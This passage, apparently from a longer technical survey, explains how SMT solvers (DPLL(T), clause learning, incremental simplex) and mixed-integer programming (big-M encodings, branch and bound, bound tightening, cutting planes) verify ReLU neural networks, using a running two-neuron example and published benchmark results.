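Suppose the third guess made v5 false, the fourth and fifth set other variables, and the sixth makes v1 true. The first clause then forces v2 to be true, the second forces v3 and the third forces v4, which makes the last clause false. To find the cause, the solver uses resolution, the rule that "A or v" and "B or not v" together imply "A or B". It resolves the last clause with the second to remove v3, then resolves the result with the third to remove v4 and with the first to remove v2, which leaves "not v1, or v5".

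The solver adds this learned clause to its list and backjumps to level 3, where v5 is already false. This discards the fourth and fifth guesses, which had no part in the conflict. Unit propagation on the new clause then makes v1 false. Without the clause, the solver could reach the same conflict again under every combination of values for the variables guessed in between.

### Adding arithmetic

SAT solvers cannot interpret an inequality, so DPLL(T) hides the inequalities from them. Bromberger (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Linear Arithmetic*, describes the loop that most SMT solvers follow:

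1. Replace each arithmetic constraint in the formula, called an atom, by a new Boolean variable, and keep a record of which variable stands for which atom.
2. Let the SAT solver find values that make the resulting formula true.
3. Pass the corresponding constraints to the theory solver, which decides whether any numbers satisfy them all.
4. If some numbers do, the query is SAT. If not, the theory solver returns an explanation, a subset of the constraints that is already inconsistent. The SAT solver learns the clause that at least one of them is false, and continues its search.
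5. If the SAT solver has no assignments left to try, the query is UNSAT.

The theory solver therefore receives only conjunctions of constraints, which simplex can solve. In practice, solvers run step 3 on partial assignments as well as complete ones, because a conflict in a partial assignment rules out every way of completing it. They also use theory propagation, in which the theory solver returns atoms that follow from the constraints it already has.

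For a ReLU, the natural formula is "if z ≥ 0 then a = z, otherwise a = 0". Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, use essentially this form to state network queries in the standard language of SMT solvers. It amounts to two clauses, which for the first ReLU of the running example are:

- z1 < 0, or a1 = z1
- z1 ≥ 0, or a1 = 0

The second ReLU adds two clauses of the same form. The other constraints in the query y ≥ 2.5 must always hold, so the SAT solver makes no decisions about them. If it guesses that z1 ≥ 0, unit propagation gives a1 = z1, and if it guesses that z1 < 0, unit propagation gives a1 = 0.

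### A simplex method built for backtracking

A theory solver for this loop has to solve a long series of linear problems that differ by a few constraints. Earlier SMT solvers added a row to the simplex tableau for each new constraint and removed it when the search backtracked, and removing a row could itself require a pivot. *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006) avoids this extra work by fixing the tableau before the search begins.

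Their preprocessing step gives a name to every linear expression in the formula. For the running example, let d1 and d2 stand for a1 − z1 and a2 − z2. The tableau then has five rows:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- d1 = a1 − x1 − x2
- d2 = a2 − x1 + x2
- y = a1 + a2

Every atom in the query is now a bound on a single variable. For instance, the atom a1 = z1 becomes d1 = 0, or the pair of bounds d1 ≤ 0 and d1 ≥ 0. During the search, the solver changes only these bounds. It may pivot, which rewrites the rows in an equivalent form, but it never adds or removes rows.

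Most new bounds take little computation to process. The solver compares a new upper bound with the variable's lower bound and reports a conflict if the upper bound is smaller. Otherwise it stores the bound and, if the variable is non-basic and now out of range, moves its value to the bound. A procedure called Check performs the full test, repairing basic variables by pivoting, as ordinary simplex does. It goes through the variables in a fixed order, takes the first basic variable outside its bounds, swaps it with the first non-basic variable in its row that can move it in the needed direction, and sets it to the bound it violated. Always taking the first suitable variable, a policy known as Bland's rule, guarantees that Check stops.

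When no non-basic variable in the row can be adjusted to repair the basic variable's violated bound, Check fails, and the row provides the explanation. The explanation consists of the violated bound and, for each non-basic variable in the row, the bound that prevents a repair. Dutertre and de Moura point out that this set is minimal, meaning that dropping any member makes the rest consistent. They saw dramatic improvements in speed in two of their earlier solvers that produced minimal explanations, compared with a predecessor that did not.

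To backtrack, the solver restores the old bounds, which it saved on a stack. It does not need to pivot, since the rows are valid whatever the bounds are. It also does not need to restore the variables' old values. The values from the last successful Check satisfied all the bounds then in force, so they also satisfy the smaller set that remains after backtracking.

The negation of z1 ≥ 0 is the strict inequality z1 < 0, but simplex handles only non-strict bounds (≤ and ≥). The solver therefore writes the strict bound as z1 ≤ −δ, where δ is a positive number too small to matter in any other comparison. Each value and bound then has the form c + kδ, where c and k are rational numbers. To compare two of them, the solver compares c first and uses k only to break a tie. For example, the value 0 violates the bound −δ because c is 0 in both, while k is 0 in the value and −1 in the bound. If Check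 succeeds, the solver can replace δ with a specific positive number small enough to keep every bound satisfied.

With a limit of one hour per problem, the new solver settled 1,281 of 1,343 benchmark problems from the SMT community, and the best of its six competitors settled 1,114. Bromberger reports that most SMT solvers now use this version of simplex for linear arithmetic. He prefers it to the polynomial-time algorithms because it provides minimal explanations, backtracks efficiently and can resume from the previous solution.

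### Four conflicts for two ReLUs

The search on the running query starts with only the permanent bounds, −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5. We fix the variable order as x1, x2, a1, a2, z1, z2, d1, d2, y and assume the SAT solver tries the active phase first.

It guesses z1 ≥ 0, and unit propagation adds a1 = z1. Check succeeds after a few pivots with x1 = 1, x2 = 1, a1 = 2 and a2 = 0.5. On that input z2 is 0, so the second ReLU would really output 0, but no constraint on a2 is in force yet. The SAT solver then guesses z2 ≥ 0, which adds a2 = z2 and so requires d2 = 0. By now the pivots have turned the row for d2 into

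d2 = y − 2·x1 − d1.

To lower d2, Check would have to lower y, which is at its minimum of 2.5, or raise x1 or d1, which are at their maximums of 1 and 0. d2 therefore cannot go below 0.5, and Check fails. The explanation is y ≥ 2.5, x1 ≤ 1, d1 ≤ 0 and d2 ≤ 0. The first two bounds are permanent, so the learned clause needs to include only the equalities that imposed the other two.

| Phases tried | Constraints in the explanation | Clause |
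|---|---|---|
| both active | y ≥ 2.5, x1 ≤ 1, a1 = z1, a2 = z2 | a1 ≠ z1 or a2 ≠ z2 |
| first active, second inactive | y ≥ 2.5, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1, a1 = z1, a2 = 0 | a1 ≠ z1 or a2 ≠ 0 |
| first inactive, second active | y ≥ 2.5, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ −1, a1 = 0, a2 = z2 | a1 ≠ 0 or a2 ≠ z2 |
| both inactive | y ≥ 2.5, a1 = 0, a2 = 0 | a1 ≠ 0 or a2 ≠ 0 |

After the first conflict, the solver returns to level 1, where a1 = z1 still holds. The new clause rules out a2 = z2, so unit propagation makes the second ReLU inactive and adds a2 = 0. Check fails without pivoting because the tableau already contains the row a2 = y − x1 − x2 − d1, which makes a2 at least 0.5.

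This second conflict involves no new guess, because the solver had derived a2 = 0 from a1 = z1. Resolution shows that a1 = z1 alone caused the conflict, so the solver learns the one-literal clause a1 ≠ z1 and returns to level 0, where propagation makes the first ReLU permanently inactive. The solver guesses z2 ≥ 0 again and reaches the third conflict. Propagation then makes the second ReLU inactive too, and the fourth conflict occurs with no guesses left to undo, so the query is UNSAT.

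The solver made three guesses but still had to refute all four phase combinations, just as a row-by-row check of the whole table would. This is because the encoding enforces neither "a = z" nor "a = 0" until the SAT solver settles a ReLU's phase. Until then, the theory solver can give a any value, so y can be as large as the query requires while either ReLU in this network is undecided.

The solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Suppose a network takes n inputs between −1 and 1, applies a ReLU to each, and adds up the results to give an output y. Bounding each neuron separately shows that y is at most n. But with the disjunctive encoding, the solver finds no conflict with the query y ≥ n + 0.5 until it has fixed all n phases. Each explanation then involves all n ReLUs and excludes only one combination of phases, so the theory solver has to produce 2^n explanations,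 which is more than a million for n = 20.

Adding linear constraints that hold in both phases reduces this work. Two of them, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, only limit a from below, so they don't help refute a query that needs y to be large. The sloping upper line of the triangle relaxation helps because it limits a from above. If the two-ReLU query includes the triangles from the start, settling one ReLU as inactive is enough for a conflict, since the other can contribute at most 2. The solver can then finish after three conflicts instead of four, and two of the resulting clauses involve only one ReLU each. Ehlers found that adding his linear approximation of the network to the formula also made an ordinary SMT solver faster. General-purpose solvers do badly without such constraints. In preliminary experiments by Isac and colleagues, the SMT solver cvc5 did not settle any query about the 300-neuron collision-avoidance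 networks within two hours.

### Whether learned clauses help with networks

Clause learning made SAT solvers practical for circuits and programs, where a contradiction often depends on only a few gates or statements. The clause learned from such a contradiction is short, so it applies in many parts of the search. A clause with k literals excludes 1/2^k of all assignments, so a two-literal clause excludes a quarter of them and a twenty-literal clause excludes about one in a million.

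Clauses from networks may be longer because an explanation contains one bound for every variable in the failed row. In a fully connected layer, each neuron depends on every neuron in the layer before, so its row has many variables, and pivoting combines these rows into others that are just as full. Even a minimal explanation can therefore involve hundreds of phases.

The evidence for this is mixed. Ehlers, who built one of the first network verifiers on top of a SAT solver, observed that conflicts often involve relatively few neurons. After a conflict, his verifier looks for these neurons by allowing each phase constraint to be violated by some amount and solving further linear programs to see which constraints need the allowance. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the learned clauses for the largest network, which had 62,464 neurons, averaged 16 literals. The paper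 calculates that one such clause can rule out 2^62448 assignments, but this is only one in 65,536 of the total.

The same paper reports that its verifier, NeuralSAT, solved 53% more problems on a hard benchmark when it could restart, which means abandoning all its guesses but keeping the clauses it had learned. This suggests that clause learning helps, because a restart would achieve little without learned clauses. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiment turned off only restarts, and both versions used clause learning.

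Isac and colleagues derive short clauses from the proofs that their theory solver already produces. When simplex refutes a branch, its Farkas multipliers show which bounds the refutation used. If a bound comes from a phase decision, that decision goes into the clause. If it comes from an earlier deduction, the program examines the proof of that deduction in the same way, until only decisions and the original constraints remain. On UNSAT queries, the resulting verifier, PICID, was on average 2.3 to 5 times faster than Marabou, the verifier it extends, but the results on SAT queries were mixed. PICID also uses a modern SAT solver and a different rule for choosing which ReLU to split, so the clauses may not account for all of the speedup.

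*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison, running Marabou with and without a store of learned conflicts. The tests used series of related queries about one network, such as a search for the largest ε at which an image classifier is robust. A clause learned from one query remains valid for any query with a smaller input region or a stricter output condition. For example, the four clauses in the table above also hold for the query y ≥ 2.6, but not for y ≥ 1.5.

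| Task | Conflicts stored per task | Times a stored conflict had an effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, handwritten digits | 107.4 | 8.2 | 1.35 times faster |
| Input splitting, spacecraft docking | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.92 times faster |
| Finding the pixels that decide a classification, traffic signs | 92.1 | 2.3 | slightly smaller pixel sets |

An effect means that the SAT solver closed a branch or fixed a phase because of stored conflicts. The first task had one effect for every 13 stored conflicts, and the third task had one for every 40. The third row also covers only 70 of the 1,000 images tried, since the others produced no conflicts to reuse. Most clauses were thus never used, as expected if they are long, but the few that were used saved up to half of the running time.

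So the claim that explanations in networks involve many neurons is too strong. Verifiers can find short explanations with extra computation, and the resulting clauses bring moderate gains. None of these experiments shows the kind of speed-up that made SAT solving an industrial tool.

### Networks as they run on a machine

Besides encoding ReLUs, a user of an SMT solver can combine constraints with "and", "or" and "not" in any way, both in the property and in the description of the system, and the SAT solver handles the logical structure. Specialised verifiers do not always allow this. PICID does not yet accept a disjunction as a query, so Isac and colleagues had to split each robustness query about handwritten digits into nine, one for each wrong digit.

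SMT solvers also support theories other than real arithmetic, which matters because a deployed network does not compute with real numbers. To save memory and energy, engineers often quantise a network, which means storing its weights and intermediate values with few bits. A common choice is fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole number divided by a fixed power of two.

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, show how quantisation can break a property. Their example network computes

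ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2),

and its output must be at least 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). In real arithmetic the output is 2.745, so the property holds. With six bits after the binary point, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64 if the machine rounds them down, and the output drops to about 2.69. A verifier that reasons about real numbers would approve a network that fails on the device.

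Overflow can cause worse errors. Suppose the running example uses a format that covers only the numbers from −2 up to just below 2. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs output 1, and their sum, 2, wraps around to −2. This implementation can therefore produce a negative y, which is impossible over the reals.

The theory of bit-vectors can express such behaviour exactly. Each variable is a fixed-length string of bits, and the operations work as they do on a processor, including wrap-around. A solver typically translates the formula into pure SAT, with one Boolean variable per bit and a circuit for every addition and multiplication. Computing the full product of two unknown 16-bit numbers takes 256 one-bit products and the adders to combine them. A separate theory of floating-point numbers covers networks that run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, including the rounding after each operation.

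The worst-case difficulty of the resulting problems depends on the operations allowed. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) uses a fixed-width bit-vector logic for which satisfiability is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU queries over the reals. Richer bit-vector logics can be harder, and Sena and colleagues cite a proof that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones.

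Sena and colleagues verify a network's C code instead of a mathematical description. They add an "assume" instruction to restrict the inputs to a region and an "assert" instruction to state the requirement on the outputs. The software model checker ESBMC then converts the program into an SMT formula and passes it to a solver. Because the method starts from code, it isn't limited to ReLUs. It replaces smooth activation functions with lookup tables, which are an approximation unless the device running the network uses the same tables.

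Their main tests used two very small networks. One classifies iris flowers from four measurements and has seven hidden neurons. The other recognises vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images and has hidden layers of ten and four neurons. The team checked 52 robustness properties of these networks, using 8-, 16- and 32-bit numbers. Most runs on small and medium-sized networks finished within minutes, and the team reports verifying networks with hundreds of neurons in under an hour.

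Yices was sometimes a hundred times faster than Boolector and Bitwuzla, and Z3 failed to complete most of the runs. Preprocessing mattered even more than the choice of solver. Without algebraic simplification of expressions, every run exhausted the machine's 128 gigabytes of memory. Slicing, which deletes the parts of a program that cannot affect the assertion, is standard for ordinary software but helped only a little here. Sena and colleagues suspect this is because most neurons contribute to the output.

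Another of their experiments is relevant to the weakness of the disjunctive encoding. Before calling the SMT solver, the team used Frama-C, a program-analysis tool, to calculate a range for each variable in the code, and added these ranges to the formula as assumptions. This made verification up to a hundred times faster for properties that hold, but made no visible difference for properties that fail, probably because the solver already found counterexamples quickly.

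## How mixed-integer programming handles the same choice

In mixed-integer programming, each unstable ReLU gets an extra variable p, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. Linear constraints make the ReLU's output match the phase given by p. The query then consists only of linear constraints and whole-number requirements, so an optimisation solver can handle it without a SAT solver.

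### The big-M encoding

Suppose, as before, that a ReLU's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and call its output a. The standard encoding has four inequalities:

- a ≥ z
- a ≥ 0
- a ≤ z − l·(1 − p)
- a ≤ u·p

With p = 1, the inequality a ≤ z − l·(1 − p) becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, it forces a = z, and since a ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. The inequality a ≤ u·p becomes a ≤ u, which holds anyway. With p = 0, a ≤ u·p becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0 and z cannot be positive. The inequality a ≤ z − l·(1 − p) becomes a ≤ z − l, which allows a = 0 because z is never below l. The constants −l and u must be large enough that each upper limit excludes no valid values when it should not apply. Modellers often write a single large number M for such constants, hence the name "big-M".

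*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that, if the bounds are valid, some p in {0, 1} satisfies the inequalities if and only if a = max(0, z). Encoding every ReLU this way and adding the equations for the weighted sums therefore describes the whole network exactly. If the bound u were too small, a ≤ u·p would exclude outputs that the network produces, and the solver could miss a counterexample.

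A ReLU that stays in one phase throughout the input region needs no binary variable p, because a single linear equation describes it. The number of binary variables therefore equals the number of unstable ReLUs, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, similarly encode the maximum of several quantities with one binary variable per candidate, exactly one of which must equal 1. They use this to compare the correct label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels. If the upper bound on one wrong label's score is below the lower bound on another's, the first label can never be the maximum, so the encoding can leave it out.

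Letting p take any value from 0 to 1 recovers the triangle relaxation. For a fixed z, the limit u·p rises with p and the limit z − l·(1 − p) falls, so a can be largest where they meet, at p = (z − l)/(u − l). Both limits then equal u·(z − l)/(u − l), which is the sloping upper side of the triangle. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) give this short proof of what they call a folklore result in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*. A MILP solver thus starts from the same linear program that Ehlers used to approximate a network.

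### Branch and bound

A MILP solver first drops the whole-number requirements and solves the resulting linear program, called the root relaxation. If every p in the solution is 0 or 1, the solver is done. Otherwise it picks a p with a fractional value and branches, creating one subproblem with p = 0 and another with p = 1. Each subproblem has its own relaxation and may need further branching, so the subproblems form a tree and are called nodes.

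During the search, the solver keeps track of the incumbent, which is the best solution so far that meets all the requirements, including the whole-number ones. It also tracks the dual bound, a limit that no solution can beat, which comes from the relaxations of the nodes still open. When the dual bound equals the incumbent's value, the incumbent is optimal. According to *Para-B&B* (2026), the solver can close a node without branching if the node's relaxation has no solution, its bound is no better than the incumbent's value, or the relaxation's solution already has whole numbers where they are required.

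In the running example, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper limits on a1 are z1 + 2·(1 − p1) and 2·p1, and those on a2 have the same form. The solver maximises y = a1 + a2.

| Fixed so far | Greatest y in the relaxation | Where the solver finds it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (root) | 3 | input (1, −1), with p1 = ½ and p2 = 1 | branch on p1 |
| p1 = 0 | 2 | input (1, −1), with p2 = 1 | first incumbent, node closed |
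| p1 = 1 | 3 | input (1, 1), with p2 = ½ | branch on p2 |
| p1 = 1, p2 = 0 | 2 | input (1, 1) | no better than the incumbent, closed |
| p1 = 1, p2 = 1 | 2 | any input with x1 = 1 | no better than the incumbent, closed |

The solver finds a maximum of 2 after solving five linear programs and closing three leaves. The root relaxation reaches 3 at every input with x1 = 1, including (1, 0), where both p1 and p2 would be ¾. Simplex stops at a corner of the feasible region, and at (1, −1) only p1 is fractional. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (Rothberg, 2026) describes a step in the commercial solver Gurobi that searches among equally good relaxation solutions for one with fewer fractional values.

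The plain SMT encoding needed four refutations for the same query. With mixed-integer programming, the node with p1 = 0 closes before the solver has settled the second ReLU, because the relaxation already limits a2 to 2. This advantage comes from the constraints rather than from branch and bound, since adding the triangle constraints also saved a conflict in the SMT search. The gap can be much wider in larger networks. In the earlier example of n ReLUs with one input each, the plain SMT encoding needs 2^n explanations, but the root relaxation limits each output to 1, so a single linear program refutes the query.

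Maximising y also gives the margin, here 0.5, and shows whether the property holds for every other threshold. An unfinished search can also settle some thresholds. After the first three linear programs, the solver has an incumbent of 2 and a dual bound of 3. The incumbent disproves "y is always below 1.5", and the dual bound proves "y is always below 3.5". A user who cares only about 2.5 can stop the solver as soon as the dual bound falls below that value, though this saves no work in such a small tree.

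### The rest of a MILP solver

A modern solver usually branches only as a last resort. According to Rothberg, who works at Gurobi, it first brings the dual bound and the incumbent as close together as it can.

The solver begins with presolve, which replaces the problem with a smaller one that has tighter constraints and the same optimum. After solving the root relaxation, it adds cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that hold for every solution with whole numbers but exclude some solutions of the relaxation. Gurobi 13.0 has 26 types of them. After each round of cutting planes, the solver normally reoptimises with the dual simplex method, which can continue from the previous solution when constraints have been added. A new bound on one variable can also imply bounds on others. If p is fixed at 0, for example, a ≤ u·p gives a = 0.

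Primal heuristics look for good incumbents before branching produces them. Gurobi has 52, most of which fix some variables and solve the smaller problem that remains. Rothberg measured their effect on a standard collection of 1,065 MILP problems. Some of these problems needed at least ten nodes and already had a solution when the solver finished its work at the root. For these, that solution was on average within 2% of the best one the solver found in 10,000 seconds.

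For a network, any input in the region gives a feasible solution, because running the network on it determines all the other variables. A better incumbent is an input that comes closer to breaking the property, so the heuristics are in effect searching for counterexamples. General-purpose heuristics do not exploit this structure. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which Gurobi did not reliably find feasible solutions for a larger image classifier.

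The choice of solver matters because solvers do much more than run the basic algorithm. Tjeng and colleagues gave three solvers the same encoding of a handwritten-digit classifier. Gurobi took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 18.9 and 35.8 seconds. GLPK also ran out of time on almost 4% of the images.

### Why bounds decide performance

The big-M encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but its relaxation is only as tight as those bounds. Suppose the running example used bounds of −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2. The root relaxation would allow y to reach 11, and the node with p1 = 0 would allow 6. Without further tightening, the solver would have to branch on p2 in both halves of the tree. It would solve seven linear programs and check all four combinations of phases, like the plain SMT encoding. Tight bounds can also show that a ReLU is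 stable, which removes its binary variable. Very large constants can turn small rounding errors into wrong answers.

The simplest source of bounds is interval arithmetic, the neuron-by-neuron method from the running example. It treats the neurons of a layer as independent, which is why it allowed y to reach 4, twice the true maximum. If every layer introduced the same factor of two, the ranges would be about a thousand times too wide after ten layers. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that constants computed with interval arithmetic typically do grow exponentially with depth.

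Optimisation-based bound tightening, which Ehlers also used, accounts for the dependence between neurons by minimising and maximising each weighted sum subject to the constraints of the layers before it. According to *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), the usual practice is to solve the relaxed problem, which is a linear program. Solving the full MILP for each neuron gives exact bounds, but the solving time can grow exponentially in the later layers. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can stop the solver early and still use its dual bound, which is valid at every stage.

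Tjeng and colleagues use a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening, which starts with interval arithmetic and turns to linear programming only if a ReLU's phase is still undecided. Once a bound shows that the phase is fixed, they stop, because a tighter bound would not improve the encoding. In the first layer they use interval arithmetic alone, because the inputs are independent and the bounds are already exact.

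They removed one part of their method at a time to measure how much each contributed. The test network was a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to make its robustness easier to prove. For each test image, the verifier had to determine whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the classification.

| Part removed | Computing bounds (s) | Solving the MILP (s) | Total (s) | Mean number of nodes | Timed out |
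|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| restriction to the input region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| separate values for l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3% |

Without progressive tightening, the verifier used linear programming for every neuron straight away. The search trees stayed the same size, but computing the bounds took more than twice as long.

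For the third row, Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds that hold for every possible image, instead of only those within 0.1 of the test image. The verifier can reuse these bounds for all images, and the table leaves out the 3,593 seconds spent computing them. But these bounds are much looser, and the MILP took about 700 times as long to solve.

The largest effect came from replacing l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as three earlier MILP verifiers did. If z ranges from −0.1 to 10, for example, the relaxation at z = 0 allows an output of at most about 0.1 with separate constants, but up to 5 with M = 10. Most of the extra time was spent computing bounds, probably because the looser constraints are also used in the linear programs for later layers. The solver stopped working on an image after 1,200 seconds, so the averages in the last two rows understate the effect.

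With every part in use, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching. On average, 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable. A second network with the same architecture but a different training method had 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. The total number of ReLUs is a much weaker guide to difficulty than the number of unstable ones. A network with 107,496 ReLUs, of which 1,906 were unstable, took 15 seconds per image, whereas one with only 500 ReLUs, of which 298 were unstable, took 312 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues also found that it helps if the bounds rule out wrong labels. The bounds ruled out about seven of the nine wrong labels for the large network and none for the small one.

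How much time to spend on bounds depends on what follows. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, studied networks that control a simple physical system. They asked how far the system's state could move in a given direction over four time steps. Each step runs the network again, so the problem behaves like one very deep network. For 100 controllers with six layers of ten ReLUs each, the results were:

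| Source of the bounds | Computing bounds (s) | Solving the MILP (s) | Solved within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| linear programming, big-M relaxation | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| linear programming, tighter relaxation | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| MILP, exact bounds | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

The solving times are averages over the problems that every method solved. For a single question, linear programming with the tighter relaxation has the lowest total time. But the bounds don't depend on the direction, so they only need to be computed once. On these averages, exact bounds are the fastest choice when checking four or more directions.

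### Stronger constraints for each neuron

Even with perfect bounds, the big-M relaxation can be loose, because the triangle depends only on the weighted sum z, not on the individual inputs. In the running example, the root relaxation allows a1 to be 1 at the input (1, −1), where the true output is 0. Anderson and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a neuron adds n inputs, each between −γ and γ, where n is even. When the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows γ·n/2. The first ReLU of the running example is the case with n = 2 and γ = 1.

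Their remedy is a set of inequalities that use the inputs separately. Let the neuron have inputs x_i between L_i and U_i, positive weights w_i and a constant b. Then its output satisfies

a ≤ b·p + Σ min( w_i·(x_i − L_i·(1 − p)), w_i·U_i·p ).

For a negative weight, L_i and U_i swap. Choosing the first term of the minimum for every input gives a ≤ z − l·(1 − p), and choosing the second for every input gives a ≤ u·p, where l and u are the bounds from interval arithmetic. Choosing the first term for some inputs and the second for others gives new inequalities. Anderson and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with a ≥ z and a ≥ 0, form the tightest linear description of a single neuron.

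A neuron with n inputs has 2^n such inequalities, too many to write down. The solver can start from the big-M encoding and add inequalities as cutting planes when the current relaxation violates them. It can quickly find the most violated one by picking the smaller term for each input independently.

In the running example, the mixed choices include a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. The root solution at (1, −1) has a1 = 1, which violates the first inequality because 1 + x2 = 0 there, so the solver adds that inequality. The relaxation still reaches 3, but now only at (1, 1), where a2 = 1 violates a2 ≤ 1 − x2. The solver adds this inequality too, and summing the two gives y ≤ 2. The solver therefore settles the problem with three linear programs and no branching.

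Anderson and colleagues tested the method on 100 robustness problems for a small digit classifier, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The average time was 174 seconds with their cutting planes and 1,233 seconds with Gurobi's own. Without cutting planes, Gurobi ran out of time on every problem. An older formulation, which is just as tight but gives each neuron its own copy of all its inputs, took 890 seconds. Sosnin and Tsay's tighter relaxation is a compromise between big-M and this older formulation. It splits each weighted sum into a few parts and adds variables for the parts instead of for every input.

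On a larger classifier, Anderson and colleagues compared only the dual bounds at the root, where a bound below 0 would prove robustness. The big-M relaxation gave a bound of 302 in 3 seconds, and adding their cutting planes lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cutting planes reached 247 but took 613 seconds. Their cutting planes thus tightened the relaxation much faster than Gurobi's, but none of the bounds was close to proving robustness.

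*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that even when each neuron is described perfectly, the relaxation of the network can still mix activation patterns that cannot occur together. The single-neuron inequalities happen to be enough in the running example, but deeper networks generally still need branching.

### Fewer binary variables

The search can also be shrunk by using fewer binary variables than there are unstable ReLUs. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some of these variables are unnecessary, depending on the direction of optimisation. Suppose the solver is minimising a quantity in which a ReLU's output a has a positive weight. The solver lowers a until it reaches the limit set by a ≥ 0 or a ≥ z, which gives the exact output, a = max(0, z), without a binary variable. If a has a negative weight, the solver raises it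 instead, and the relaxation lets it go above the true output. Maximising reverses the two cases.

In the running example, both ReLUs have a weight of 1 in y. Minimising y therefore needs no binary variables, and one linear program gives the answer 0. Maximising y needs a binary variable for each ReLU, so the method would not shorten the search tree above.

Verifiers often compute both a lower and an upper bound for a neuron. Each unstable ReLU in the layer just before it then needs a binary variable for only one of the two bounds, which halves the total number of binary variables for that layer. ReLUs further back do not benefit in general, because they may feed several neurons, some of which the solver is maximizing and others minimizing. Xu and colleagues extend this reduction to other layers by bounding the network one layer at a time, so that each hidden layer is temporarily the last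 one.

They also state a theorem that no complete method can use fewer binary variables unless P equals NP. This can hold only for networks in general, not for every individual network, because Liao and colleagues had already described a small network in which a ReLU two layers before the output needs no binary variable either. Liao and colleagues had also noticed the effect of the signs of the last layer's weights, but used it to rank ReLUs rather than to build a complete encoding.

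The measured gains are moderate. Xu and colleagues compared their encoding with a standard one on ten networks, using 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. Their encoding solved one to six more images per network and reduced the average time, including timeouts, by 1.8% to 23.5%. The standard encoding in their paper uses a single constant M for both bounds, a choice that greatly slowed Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. Xu and colleagues' encoding also uses M, so the comparison is fair, but the gain over a well-tuned big-M encoding may be different.

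Xu and colleagues' complete verifier, LayerABS, did much better than the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. On a network with six layers of 100 ReLUs, it timed out on 17 images instead of 34 and halved the average time. Most of this improvement comes from working in stages rather than from their encoding. LayerABS first tries fast approximate bounds, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if both attempts fail. When Xu and colleagues replaced their encoding inside LayerABS with the standard one, the average time rose by less than a tenth.

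Liao and colleagues use a partial MILP, which gives binary variables to a few important ReLUs and uses the triangle relaxation, which is not exact, for the rest. They choose the important ReLUs by solving one linear program and measuring how far each ReLU's output in the solution is from its true value, weighted by that ReLU's effect on the neuron under study. In the root solution of the running example, a1 is 1 where the true output is 0, while a2 is exact, so the first ReLU would get a binary variable. On one image classifier, four ReLUs chosen this way gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by an earlier rule.

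The resulting bounds are valid but may be too loose to settle a query. Within any practical time limit, though, they can be tighter than those from full MILP. On a classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, partial MILP gave tighter bounds than full MILP in less than a tenth of the time. Even on a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, which had not been trained for easy verification, full MILP proved robustness for just 40% of the images when given 10,000 seconds per image. Attacks had found counterexamples for only about 10%, so about half the images remained undecided.

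## What each community asks of a solver

A query that a MILP solver leaves undecided is a failure for someone verifying a network. When time runs out, someone using the same solver to plan delivery routes usually still has a workable plan (the incumbent), and the dual bound may show that no other plan is more than 1% cheaper. Optimisation researchers designed their solvers for users like the route planner, whereas SMT researchers designed theirs for tools that prove facts about programs and circuits. Both kinds of solver run simplex, but most of their other design choices differ.

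### Goals and design choices

An SMT solver stops when it finds a solution or has ruled out every case. A MILP solver looks for the best solution, so it normally continues after finding the first one. It can still answer a yes-or-no question if the user sets the objective to the constant 0, as King (2014) explains in *Effective Algorithms for the Satisfiability of Quantifier-Free Formulas*, because every solution is then optimal and the solver stops at the first. To check a network's output against a threshold this way, the user writes the threshold as a constraint, such as y ≥ 2.5, and the answer no longer includes the margin by which the property holds.

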